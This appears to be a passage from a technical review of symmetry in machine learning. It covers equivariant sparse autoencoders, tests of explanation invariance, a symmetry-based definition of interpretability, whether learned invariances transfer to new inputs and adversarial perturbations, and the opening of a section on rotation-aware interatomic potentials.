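In real networks, features rarely match single neurons, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each one a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Its encoder converts the activations a into a long list of strengths, almost all of them zero, and its decoder adds up vectors from a learned dictionary in those proportions:

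a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The strengths zᵢ can't be negative. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides.

In the four-unit layer, no single dictionary vector can be scaled to give both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder therefore needs four features for one kind of curve, and nothing in the dictionary marks them as related. With 16 rotations and their mirror images, it could need 32. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a dictionary with one entry per kind of feature learns directions that match none of them, while a dictionary with room for every orientation fills up with overlapping vectors that are harder to interpret.

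### Group crosscoders

Gorton's remedy is to show the autoencoder what happens to the activations when the image turns. The network processes an image and all its transformed copies, 32 versions in total. A group crosscoder receives only the activations for the original, and must predict the activations at the matching point in every version. Each dictionary vector therefore has 32 blocks, one per transformation. With four units and four turns, the vector for an upright curve would be

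(1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1)

The vector for a curve that starts at 90 degrees has the same blocks in the same cyclic order, beginning one place later. To find such relatives, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one feature in every way that the group allows and keeps the best match:

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g·fⱼ)

Comparing a single feature's blocks with one another shows the feature's own symmetry. In the fifth layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, the blocks of a curve feature matched again only after a full turn. Those of a line feature also matched after a half turn, as expected, because a line looks the same upside down.

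When Gorton plotted the features by similarity, they fell into families much like those earlier researchers had proposed. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct groups. Some of the improvement must come from the similarity measure, because the first plot used S, which counts rotated versions of a feature as near-identical, and the second used plain cosine similarity, which doesn't. Gorton outlines a way to compare an ordinary autoencoder's features across transformed images, but reports no results from it.

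The method is also costly for large groups, because each feature needs a block for every transformation.

### One feature and a matrix that turns it

Erdogan and Lucic store each feature once. They assume that turning the input leaves the strengths alone and changes only the directions:

a(gx) = ρ(g)a(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) ρ(g)dᵢ

For quarter turns, every ρ(g) is a power of one matrix M. In the four-unit layer, M is the action matrix from the four-pixel example, and applying M repeatedly to the feature d = (1, 0, 0, 0) gives all four orientations, d, Md, M²d and M³d.

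The two parts train separately:

1. The autoencoder learns to give the same strengths for every turned copy of an image. In the simplest of three versions, it receives the activations for a turned copy and must reconstruct those for the upright original.
2. The matrix M starts as the identity and learns to minimise ‖a(gᵖx) − Mᵖa(x)‖² over images and numbers of turns p. Groups with reflections need a second matrix.

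To recover the activations for a rotated image, one reconstructs the activations for the upright image and multiplies them by Mᵖ. This requires knowing p and having a convention for which orientation is upright, which is arbitrary for a galaxy.

The matrix M is a learned answer to a problem from the section on measurement, where nobody knew how a hidden layer's activations should transform. Erdogan and Lucic tested it on five networks. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the turned activations that each choice of M explains, for quarter turns:

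| Network | Images | M = identity | Learned M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | Shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| MLP autoencoder | Shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 |
| Vision transformer | Shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| Galaxy network | Galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| Blood-cell network | Cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

On the shapes, a learned matrix explained more than 97 per cent of the variance for all three networks, with or without reflections. This is impressive for the convolutional autoencoder, whose activations change almost completely when the image turns, but much less so for the vision transformer, where assuming no change already explains 95 per cent. Of the variance that this assumption leaves unexplained, the learned matrix accounts for 99 per cent in the convolutional autoencoder, 62 per cent in the vision transformer, 48 per cent in the cell network and 37 per cent in the galaxy network.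 In the last two, the matrix doesn't capture most of the change under rotation, which may not be linear.

The equation also allows only one rotation for the whole image. An image with one upright curve and one rotated by 90 degrees gives the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) in the four-unit layer. No power of M turns a multiple of d into this vector, so the dictionary needs a second curve feature.

### Better features, worse reconstructions

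The first test used artificial data with known features. Each input had 16 dimensions and was a sum of a few vectors from a set of 8, 16, 18 or 32. With more than 16, the vectors can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another. A single matrix rotated all the vectors together. Erdogan and Lucic compared their equivariant autoencoders with group crosscoders and with ordinary autoencoders that had either the same number of features or four times as many. As interference grew, the equivariant autoencoders matched the true features more closely and were better at detecting which ones were present, but they reconstructed the inputs less accurately.

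These data satisfy the method's assumption exactly, so this is close to a best case. Even so, when the upright orientation was chosen at random, the average cosine similarity between learned and true features was only 0.73 to 0.88, depending on the version and the number of features.

Nobody has a list of the true features of real networks, so Erdogan and Lucic trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the image from the autoencoder's output. For the shape images, the probes covered 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a given shape, or contains it in a given orientation. With results averaged over the three networks, the equivariant autoencoders did better in 79 of the 80 comparisons.

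In the largest setting with reflections, the equivariant autoencoder was only slightly better than the best ordinary autoencoder at detecting whether a shape was present, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.85 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). Its advantage was much larger for detecting whether the shape was present in a given orientation, where the scores were 0.84 and 0.55. Some of this larger gap may come from extra information, because the equivariant reconstruction uses the true number of turns p, while an ordinary autoencoder has to recover the orientation from the activations.

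The galaxy and cell experiments avoid this problem. Their labels (four galaxy shapes and 18 types of blood cell) don't depend on orientation, and the probes used only the strengths, not p. The equivariant autoencoders again gave the most accurate probes. The best of the three training versions differed between the two datasets, so it isn't yet clear which one to use in general.

Ordinary autoencoders reconstructed the galaxy and cell activations more accurately than equivariant ones. On the shapes, equivariant autoencoders did better than ordinary ones of the same size for the two small autoencoder networks, but worse for the vision transformer. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still learn less useful features.

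There is a general reason to expect this. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that an encoder can mix its features in any invertible way without affecting the reconstruction, provided the decoder undoes the mixing. This is a parameter symmetry of the autoencoder. Requiring few non-zero strengths rules out most mixtures, but several different sparse dictionaries can still reach similar scores. We therefore can't conclude from a low reconstruction error that the dictionary holds the right features. A high error is still a problem, because it leaves part of the activations unexplained.

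Erdogan and Lucic also caution that probes on the raw activations often do better than probes on any of the autoencoders. The equivariant features matched the raw activations on galaxies once the probes could use enough of them. For someone who only wants to classify cells, the raw activations are the better choice. The features have to be justified by how well they help people understand or change the network, which probing doesn't measure. A more direct test is to multiply the activations for an upright image by the matrix M, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output matches the output for the turned image.

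### Explanations that move with the input

Other methods, such as saliency maps, explain a single prediction. Suppose a model gives exactly the same diagnosis for a recording of a heartbeat and for a copy shifted in time. If the map for the original highlights one spike, the map for the copy should highlight the same spike in its new place. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn this requirement into a score. For a saliency map e(x), it is

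average over g of cos( e(gx), ρ(g)e(x) )

A score of 1 means that the map moves exactly with the input. For explanations that should stay the same, they drop ρ(g). These include lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and lists of the human concepts present in the input. (For yes-or-no concepts, the share of matching entries replaces the cosine.)

The pixel sum p + q + r + s shows how an interpretability method can fail. One common way to measure a pixel's importance is to replace it with a baseline value and record how much the output drops. With an all-black baseline, the image (1, 0, 0, 0) gets the map (1, 0, 0, 0), and its turned copy gets the turned map. With the baseline (½, 0, 0, 0), the original gets (½, 0, 0, 0), so the copy should get (0, ½, 0, 0), but it gets (−½, 1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between the expected and actual maps is 0.89, and the average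 over all four turns is 0.92. Since the model is invariant to turns, the error comes entirely from the explanation.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove when the main types of method are safe:

- Saliency methods based on gradients or on replacing inputs pass if the baseline is itself unchanged by every transformation, and if the transformations only rearrange the inputs.
- Methods that rank training examples by their effect on the loss always pass, because the loss depends on the input only through the model's output.
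- Methods that read a hidden layer are sure to pass only if that layer is invariant.

The two-unit pixel-sum network illustrates the last condition. Its output is invariant but its hidden layer isn't, so a concept classifier attached to that layer can give different answers for an image and its rotated copy. The condition makes sense only for concepts that the transformation leaves unchanged. "Upside down", for example, should apply to only one of the two images.

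Experiments on classifiers of heartbeats, molecules, point clouds, text and images confirmed these results. Methods with random baselines, such as Gradient Shap, often gave different explanations for inputs that the model treated identically. When an explanation should be invariant, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest averaging it over transformed copies of the input. The average is exactly invariant if it covers the whole group and approximately invariant if it uses a random sample of copies. Averaging an ordinary sparse autoencoder's feature strengths in this way would also make them invariant without retraining, so it would be a useful comparison for equivariant sparse autoencoders.

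The test is harder to use on learned symmetries. In image classifiers that were only nearly invariant, predictions barely changed under rotations and reflections, but the gradients behind the saliency maps lost their equivariance during training. This can happen because a small change in output can have a steep slope. For example, adding 0.01 sin 100θ to an invariant output, where θ is the orientation of the input, changes the output by at most 0.01, but the slope can reach 1 per radian. A saliency map based on gradients would correctly show this slope.

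A low score therefore shows a fault in the method only when the model is exactly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar also warn against assuming that a method robust on such a model remains robust on a nearly invariant one. A high score alone doesn't prove much either, because a map that marks every pixel as equally important scores 1 under every rearrangement of the pixels, whatever the model computes.

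### Four symmetries as a definition

Barbiero and colleagues propose that four symmetries relating a model to its user define interpretability. Each addresses a problem that the previous one leaves open.

The first, inference equivariance, requires that a person can predict the model's output. With a model that labels photographs, for example, a person can describe a photograph in their own terms and predict the label from the description, or can run the model and translate its label into those terms. Both methods should give the same answer.

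Checking this for every input is infeasible, since even for 10 × 10 images with only black and white pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible inputs. The second symmetry, information invariance, therefore requires a short summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output and drops the rest. For example, a summary for telling cats from dogs can leave out the brightness of any single pixel.

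The third, concept-closure invariance, requires that the terms in the summary keep their meaning when translated. For example, "noir" picks out the same objects as "black", but "un" doesn't. Likewise, a model's concept of red should apply to the things that people call red.

A person could meet all three requirements and still not know how the model combines its concepts. Structural invariance requires that the model belong to a class of functions that its user can reason about. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches, x₁ and x₂, is on. No weighted sum of the switches computes this rule, so a student who can reason only about weighted sums can't reproduce it. A researcher who also allows a bend at one point can write the rule as x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

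The best argument for the proposal is that it turns a vague aim into requirements that people can check and build for. For example, a medical risk score may have to rise whenever a risk factor rises, and a designer can restrict the model to functions with this structural property. A concept bottleneck model builds in the shared vocabulary by first predicting concepts that people have labelled and then computing its answer from those alone. The definition also excludes sparse autoencoders, which Barbiero and colleagues disqualify because the path from their features to the output can be any function. An equivariant sparse autoencoder would fail for the same reason, even if its features transform correctly under rotation.

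### A commuting diagram is not a group

"Symmetry" in this proposal mostly means that a diagram commutes, meaning that two routes through it give the same result. The equation f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) also describes two routes to one result, but the same function f appears on both sides, and the transformations g can be combined and undone. In inference equivariance, one route uses the model and the other uses the person's mental model. The translation from pixels to a description usually can't be undone, because many photographs fit the same words. There is therefore no group, so results about orbits, generators and irreducible components don't carry over.

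The sequel, published in June 2026, moves closer to the usual meaning. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, reduce the four symmetries to three and state each as a condition on transformations, using a model that recognises apples:

1. Any change that increases a concept for the person must increase it for the model. If enlarging an apple makes it bigger to a person, the model's score for size must rise.
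2. Any change that leaves all the shared concepts alone must leave the output alone. Turning an apple upside down doesn't make it less round, so it must not affect the answer.
3. The way the output depends on the concepts must survive certain operations on functions. For example, a linear function of a concept c doesn't change when we replace each value by the average of the values at c + δ and c − δ. The function c² fails, because the average is c² + δ².

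Even here, the changes may not form a group. Those that increase size don't, because they include neither their own inverses nor the change that does nothing. For the third condition, the answer depends on the operation. Replacing f(c) by f(−c), which leaves even functions such as c² unchanged, undoes itself when repeated, so it forms a group together with the change that does nothing. Averaging can't always be undone, since it can flatten a wave to zero.

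### From definitions to measurements

The sequel mainly adds a way to turn each condition into a measure of how far a network violates it, a training penalty and an architecture. The measure for the second condition follows the same logic as the Lie derivative. If a small step in the input changes none of the concepts, it must not change the output, so the gradient of the output must be a linear combination of the gradients of the concepts. The violation is the share of the output's gradient that is not such a combination. For inputs (x, y) and a single concept x, the violation is 0 for the output 3x, 1 for the output y, and ½ for the output x + y.

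Barbiero and colleagues applied these measures to existing models. They coloured an image of a handwritten digit in increasing shades of red and asked three vision-language models which of two copies was redder. All three often got the order wrong, and two sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. Assigning each image to the nearest of a set of reference images sorted by redness fully corrected the ranking for Moondream2, one of the three models, without retraining. Its image encoder evidently held the information, and the error arose in how the model turned it into an answer. This meets the report's standard for a useful finding because a failed test pointed to a repair, although ranking shades of red on one digit is an easy case.

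They also measured whether a language model's predictions depend on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The violation was above 0.8, and they conclude that the predictions are largely independent of the chain of thought. This violation should be compared with the value expected by chance. If there are k concept directions in a space of n dimensions, a random output direction has an expected violation of 1 − k/n, which is close to 1 whenever k is much smaller than n.

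In their most substantial experiment, Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories, with 623 concepts between the text and the prediction. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model. They then added a second component, the residual, which can use everything else in the input, and trained it so that it could not influence how the concept part learned. This closed most of the gap in perplexity. Changing a concept by hand still altered the predictions about twice as much as in a model with an unrestricted residual.

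Their evidence that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict is weaker than they suggest. The perplexity came close to the ordinary model's but didn't match it, and the residual lets the output change while every concept stays fixed, which the second condition forbids. The design does guarantee that somebody can switch off the residual and recover the interpretable part intact, but the predictions then become much worse. The concepts also came from an automatic labelling process, so the experiment tested agreement with those labels and not with a person's understanding.

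### What the definition may miss

Joshi and colleagues raised two objections in February 2026, before the sequel appeared. One is that broken symmetries haven't been linked to concrete failures. If a method violates structural invariance, for instance, it isn't clear which of its conclusions will be wrong, or on which inputs. The experiments with small language models provide one such link. In the model with an unrestricted residual, which breaks the second condition, changing a concept by hand had only about a third of the effect it had in the concept-only model, so concepts gave users less control. For most of the other symmetries and methods, nobody has yet shown how a violation leads to a failure.

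The other objection is harder to answer. Joshi and colleagues worry that if interpretability means fitting human concepts, researchers may overlook structure that matters to the model's behaviour but has no counterpart in human thinking. This would be a streetlight effect, named after the habit of searching where the light is good. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The language model that answers calendar questions by adding ordinary numbers is a mild example. Its circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 don't correspond to any concept about months, so a search limited to calendar concepts would have missed them.

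Barbiero and colleagues could reply that the definition describes which models people can understand, and that a model full of foreign structure isn't one of them. But people still have to deal with such models. The sequel's residual collects whatever the concepts leave out, and the sequel's conditions limit how it may affect the concept part but don't specify what it computes. Finding that out would take methods that start without a fixed vocabulary, including the sparse autoencoders that the definition rules out.

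## Do learned invariances survive changes in the input?

Three kinds of unfamiliar input can test an invariance that a network has learned from transformed examples. The transformation may be larger than any in training, such as a half turn after training on turns of up to 90 degrees. The transformation may be familiar but the object new, such as a rotated shoe after training on rotated digits. An attacker may also search through small changes to an image for the one that does the most harm. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. The small point-cloud transformer described earlier kept most of its accuracy on rotations larger than those in training, but this is no evidence of how well it would handle new kinds of object.

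### Rotated digits, then clothes

In 2023, Moskalev and colleagues reported a clear failure of learned invariance on new objects. They trained three versions of a five-layer network without convolutions on handwritten digits rotated to four orientations, leaving out the 9 because it turns into a 6. The first version learned from the rotated digits alone. The second had the invariance built in by sharing the first layer's weights across the four orientations and pooling the results. The third added the logit invariance error to the training objective as a penalty.

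To see whether a network bases its decision on the same parts of a digit in every orientation, they defined saliency similarity. For quarter turns, it is the score that Crabbé and van der Schaar use to test explanation methods, the average cosine between the map of a rotated image and the rotated map of the original. Here the explanation method stays fixed and the score tests the network. Moskalev and colleagues repeated the experiment with sideways shifts in place of rotations:

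| Training | Accuracy, rotations | Saliency similarity | Accuracy, shifts | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 0.17 | 96.2% | 0.57 |
| Invariance built in | 94.6% | 1.00 | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.95 |

The first two versions are almost equally accurate, but the augmented network relies on different pixels in each orientation. In its last hidden layer, rotated copies of the same digit were often far apart, though still within the region for the right class. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that this network learned a separate set of features for each orientation.

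The similarity of 0.17 probably overstates the difference between the maps, because the researchers discarded every value below 90 per cent of each map's maximum before comparing them. Suppose two distant pixels have importances of 1.00 and 0.85 in one map, and 0.85 and 1.00 in the other. The cosine between the full maps is 0.99, but after the cut each map keeps only one pixel, and the cosine is zero. The similarity of 0.95 isn't an independent finding, because they increased the penalty until the similarity reached that level. The informative result is the loss of accuracy, which was six percentage points for rotations and three for shifts.

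They then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. Even slight blending made the augmented network's predictions much less invariant, while the other two versions kept a low error throughout. The built-in version also kept a larger share of its accuracy, as did the penalised version for shifts but not for rotations.

We would expect this if each orientation has its own detectors. Training on digits makes their outputs match on digits, but the outputs can still differ on a shirt. The linear model that returned four times the top-left pixel failed for the same reason, since it matched the pixel sum on uniform grey images and few others.

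### What the penalty costs

Moskalev and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the general loss of sensitivity mentioned earlier, which they call spectral decay. Their proof is short. Take a linear network f(x) = Wx and a single transformation G, and let d = x − Gx. The logit error is ½‖Wd‖², so gradient flow on this error gives

dW/dt = −W d dᵀ,  with solution  W(t) = W(0) exp(−t d dᵀ)

The exponential shrinks the direction d by the factor exp(−t‖d‖²) and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. It stretches no direction, so it cannot increase the largest singular value of W, which is the most that the network can stretch any input.

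The proof covers less than the name suggests. Suppose a linear model of the four-pixel image starts with weights (1, 0, 0, 0), so that it returns the top-left pixel, and trains on the penalty alone, using images with one bright pixel. Its weights end at (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the length of the weight vector falls from 1 to ½. But an invariant linear function of these pixels can only be a multiple of their sum, so the model has lost exactly the sensitivity that an invariant model cannot have.

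The evidence for a wider loss of sensitivity is that the penalty considerably reduced the largest singular value of the trained networks' Jacobian, which measures the response to the most effective small input change of any kind. One version of the penalty divided the error by the squared size of the logits, so that shrinking all the logits would not lower it. Sensitivity still fell with this version, so the drop was not simply a result of shrinking the logits.

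The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) used a similar penalty with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. They tested each classifier on the original test images and again on the worst of 775 combinations of rotation and shift for each image. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary augmentation gave 94.0 per cent accuracy on the original images and 82.6 per cent in the worst case. Adding the penalty raised these to 96.2 and 90.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, worst-case accuracy rose from 58.3 to 73.5 per cent, while accuracy on the original images fell by 0.6 points.

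They also prove that, if the label stays the same under every allowed transformation, the most robust function is also the most accurate one on ordinary inputs. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can express every invariant function. Any trade-off must therefore come from limited data, the network or the way it trains. Their experiment differs from the one on digits in all of these respects. They used a convolutional network and much smaller rotations, and they chose the strength of the penalty for worst-case accuracy. (They made that choice on the test set, which flatters the result somewhat.)

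Building a symmetry into a network doesn't protect it against transformations outside that symmetry's group. Yang and colleagues tested a network designed for quarter turns, shifts and reflections. Its accuracy was 93.4 per cent on the original CIFAR-10 images but 16.9 per cent in the worst case, since its group doesn't include rotations such as 20 degrees. Training the same network with random rotations raised its worst-case accuracy to 71.6 per cent.

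### Does one class teach another?

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether networks that learn an invariance on some classes apply it to others, as people do when they recognise a piece of furniture they have never seen upside down. They used images of Japanese characters in 49 classes, with 4,828 training images in the largest class and five in the smallest, and rotated each image once by a random angle.

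The resulting classifiers were much less invariant to rotation on the small classes, as measured by the KL error. The same was true for changes in background brightness and stroke thickness. Showing the small classes more often late in training narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. In a control, every class had the same number of original images and only the number of transformed copies varied. The gap remained, so it comes mostly from how many transformations a class appears in.

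Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer a theory of when such transfer works. They consider networks with infinitely wide layers, for which training amounts to kernel regression. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The architecture fixes the kernel before training begins.

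Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, each consisting of one image and its rotated copies. Training includes every copy except one:

1. Arrange all the copies in a loop, alternating between the classes, and assume that similarity depends only on the number of steps between two copies. The table of similarities K is then circulant, like the table for the months, and its eigenvectors are waves.
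2. The labels +1, −1, +1, … form the fastest wave. Call its eigenvalue λ_N.
3. If y is the list of labels, kernel regression misses the label of the absent copy i by (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The top has size 1/λ_N, and the bottom is the average of 1/λ over all the waves.

The size of the error is therefore

error = (1/λ_N) / average of (1/λ)

An error above 1 puts the image in the wrong class. In the smallest example, each class has an image and its half turn. Let c be the similarity between these two copies, and b the similarity between any two images from different classes. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2b + c, 1 − c (twice) and 1 − 2b + c, which gives:

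| Similarity to the other class, b | Similarity to its own rotated copy, c | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Generalisation improves when the classes are further apart. It also improves when training includes more angles, because neighbouring copies are then more alike. The other class appears in both orientations throughout, but it affects the error only through b. Nothing in the formula lets the network learn from one class that rotation doesn't matter for the other. The last row is for a network with the invariance built in, which treats an image and its rotated copy as identical.

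Trained networks of ordinary width behaved in much the same way. Perin and Deny rotated handwritten digits through eight angles and left only the upright copies of one digit out of the training set. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on ordinary test images and considerably worse on the missing copies. Training for over 1,000 passes didn't help, so the networks didn't show the delayed generalisation seen in modular addition. Sampling more angles raised accuracy gradually, without a sudden jump that would suggest a network had learned the symmetry.

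Real digits don't alternate neatly in a loop, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make the table circulant. The approximation worked well for most architectures, but less well for convolutional networks that average their features over all positions before the output. These networks have shift invariance built in, and they also made surprisingly small errors on missing rotations, perhaps because an image and its rotated copy share many local patterns.

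A more basic limitation is that training changes the kernel in networks of finite width. The theory therefore can't rule out that a large network trained on varied images could learn to treat rotated copies as similar. Still, Perin and Deny cite 2025 work by Ollikka and colleagues in which people outperformed leading image networks and most vision-language models at recognising objects in unusual poses.

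To fix the problem they had diagnosed, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model on all the classes together, without class labels, to produce varied versions of any image. Augmenting the small classes with these images made the classifier more invariant on them and improved accuracy averaged over classes. They did this for brightness and stroke thickness but not for rotation, because they knew of no generative model of this type that had learned to rotate images.

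### When invariance carries over

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They pasted photographs of everyday objects onto pictures of nature and trained a separate network for each of 18 transformations, including rotation, blurring and changes of colour. They measured sensitivity in the last hidden layer. Sensitivity here is the average distance between two versions of an image that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance between two randomly chosen images. A perfectly invariant layer scores 0.

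| Test images | Trained with the transformation | Trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Objects used in training | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Invariance carried over to new objects almost perfectly. Speicher and colleagues conclude that networks stay moderately to highly invariant even on very different data. That conclusion seems generous, because a network that never trained on the transformation is nearly as invariant on CIFAR-10 (right-hand column). Training with the transformation lowers sensitivity by 0.27 on new objects, but only by 0.11 on random patterns and 0.07 on CIFAR-10.

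Architecture alone is unlikely to explain why this study and the one on digits seem to disagree. Speicher and colleagues found similar results with several architectures, and the failure on missing rotations also occurred in three very different networks. Architecture probably matters more for larger transformations. For example, if a transformer's attention scores depend only on inner products, they stay the same at every rotation angle, including angles missing from the training data.

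Differences in the data explain more. New household objects on familiar backgrounds are a mild change, while clothing is a large change for a network trained only on digits. Speicher and colleagues found much weaker transfer on random patterns, which are also a large change. Each of their training objects also appeared under the full range of the transformation, unlike the small classes of Japanese characters.

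The choice of measure probably adds to the gap. Moskalev and colleagues compared output probabilities, and a digit classifier given a picture of a shirt may switch between answers after a small change in its activations. Speicher and colleagues compared activations and divided by the typical distance between images. Applying both measures to the same networks, on the same sequence of increasingly unfamiliar images, would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of measure.

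Averaging several networks may also help. Perin and Deny cite two theoretical results from 2024, by Nordenfors and Flinth and by Gerken and Kessel, showing that ensembles trained on fully augmented data become equivariant even on inputs unlike the training data. Intuitively, if neither the random initial weights nor the data favour any orientation, training is as likely to produce a network as its rotated counterpart, and their errors cancel in the average, though each network can still fail individually.

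### Too much invariance

Training can also make a network insensitive to features that matter for other tasks. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer to identify which of ten objects had been pasted. Accuracy was 15 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a network that had never seen the pasted objects. The first network had learned to discard information about the objects because they were irrelevant to its original task.

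The same problem affects defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds. Both start from a correctly classified image x and move it by at most a distance ε:

- In a sensitivity adversarial example, the model's answer changes. The usual assumption is that so small a change leaves the correct label alone.
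- In an invariance adversarial example, the correct label changes to another valid label, but the model's answer stays the same.

The usual defence is to train a model to give the same answer everywhere within distance ε of an input x. This works only if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. Suppose the task is to count the bright pixels in a four-pixel image, and distance is the number of pixels that change. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 0), a quarter turn gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which changes two pixels but keeps the count. Adding a bright pixel gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which changes one pixel and alters the count. No choice of ε prevents errors on both images, because a model that ignores all one-pixel changes must get the second one wrong, and a model robust only to smaller changes may still get the first one wrong.

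Choosing a better distance is as hard as the original problem. If distance matched meaning perfectly, we could classify every input by finding the nearest labelled example, with only one example per class.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. For each image, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a change as successful when at least 70 per cent agreed on a new label. Changing about 26 of the 784 pixels was enough in 55 of 100 cases. On successful examples of this kind, an undefended network gave the same label as people 80 per cent of the time, while five defended networks did so between 27 and 58 per cent of the time. Networks trained against larger perturbations matched people's labels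 less often.

One network was proven to classify at least 87 per cent of the test digits correctly, even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within this limit, and the network's labels matched people's on only 12 per cent of them, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when an edit makes people read the image as a different digit.

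Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give a simple way to build such a network, which is to turn every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black before classifying. Most small changes in brightness then have no effect, but a 1 and a 4 that look different to a person can become identical. They also point out that, for a linear classifier, the largest singular value governs excessive sensitivity, while excessive invariance depends on the smallest one and on any directions the classifier sends to zero. So a fall in the largest singular value, as in spectral decay, doesn't by itself show that a network no longer responds to something important.

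The trade-off is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because tilting a house number by 20 degrees doesn't change which number it is, while changing a 3 within a fixed pixel distance may turn it into a 5. Training with small rotations and shifts made the defended networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

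### Reordered options and reworded questions

Language models should often be invariant too. The options in a four-option multiple-choice question can be listed in 24 orders, and a model should choose the same option in all of them. The letter it gives should therefore be equivariant, meaning that it changes to match the option's new position.

Accuracy measured with the answer options in only one order can hide a model's dependence on that order. Suppose a model scores the right option 2 and each of three wrong options 1, then adds 1.5 to whichever option comes first. It answers correctly only when the right option comes first, so it would score 100 per cent on a test where the answer is always A, but 25 per cent, the same as guessing, if the answers were spread evenly. Averaging each option's scores over four orders, with each option first once, cancels the bias and recovers the right answer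 every time. Real models can have order effects too. The two vision-language models in the previous section sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places.

Invariance to rewording is harder to test because paraphrases don't form a group and can't all be listed. As with the altered digits, people also have to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. "The patient can take aspirin" and "the patient can't take aspirin" differ by two characters, so a model trained to ignore small changes in wording could become too invariant. Tramèr and colleagues mention a way to check for this from Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. A good test would pair each question with a paraphrase that should not change the answer and a minimal edit that should.

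## How does a model of atoms learn rotational symmetry?

Mathematicians can completely describe the rotations and reflections of a molecule, whereas nobody can list every paraphrase of a question. The right answers for a rotated molecule follow from those for the original, since the energy stays the same and the forces on the atoms rotate with the molecule. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) used this to track rotational symmetry through every stage of a model that learns it from examples. They then changed the model based on what they found, which makes this the clearest case so far of reading a symmetry from a network and acting on the result.

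### A potential that works with arrows

An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. Chemists use these models in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations, for example to simulate a material atom by atom. Many potentials have rotational symmetry built in, which limits what they can compute. *Smooth, exact rotational symmetrization for deep learning on point clouds* (Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, 2023) gives the example of networks that receive only the distances between atoms. These distances don't change when a molecule rotates, but the networks can't tell certain arrangements of atoms apart. The paper therefore introduces the Point Edge Transformer (PET), which receives the x, y and z components of the vector from each atom to each of its neighbours.

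The version that Domina and colleagues studied works as follows:

1. For each atom, it lists all neighbours within 4.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Each neighbour becomes one token, called an edge, which holds the types of the two atoms and the distance and arrow between them.
2. A small network processes each edge separately.
3. Attention lets the edges of the same atom exchange information.
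4. Neighbouring atoms exchange messages, and steps 2 and 3 run once more.
5. For each target, a small network called a head computes a list of features, and a linear readout turns these into the prediction.

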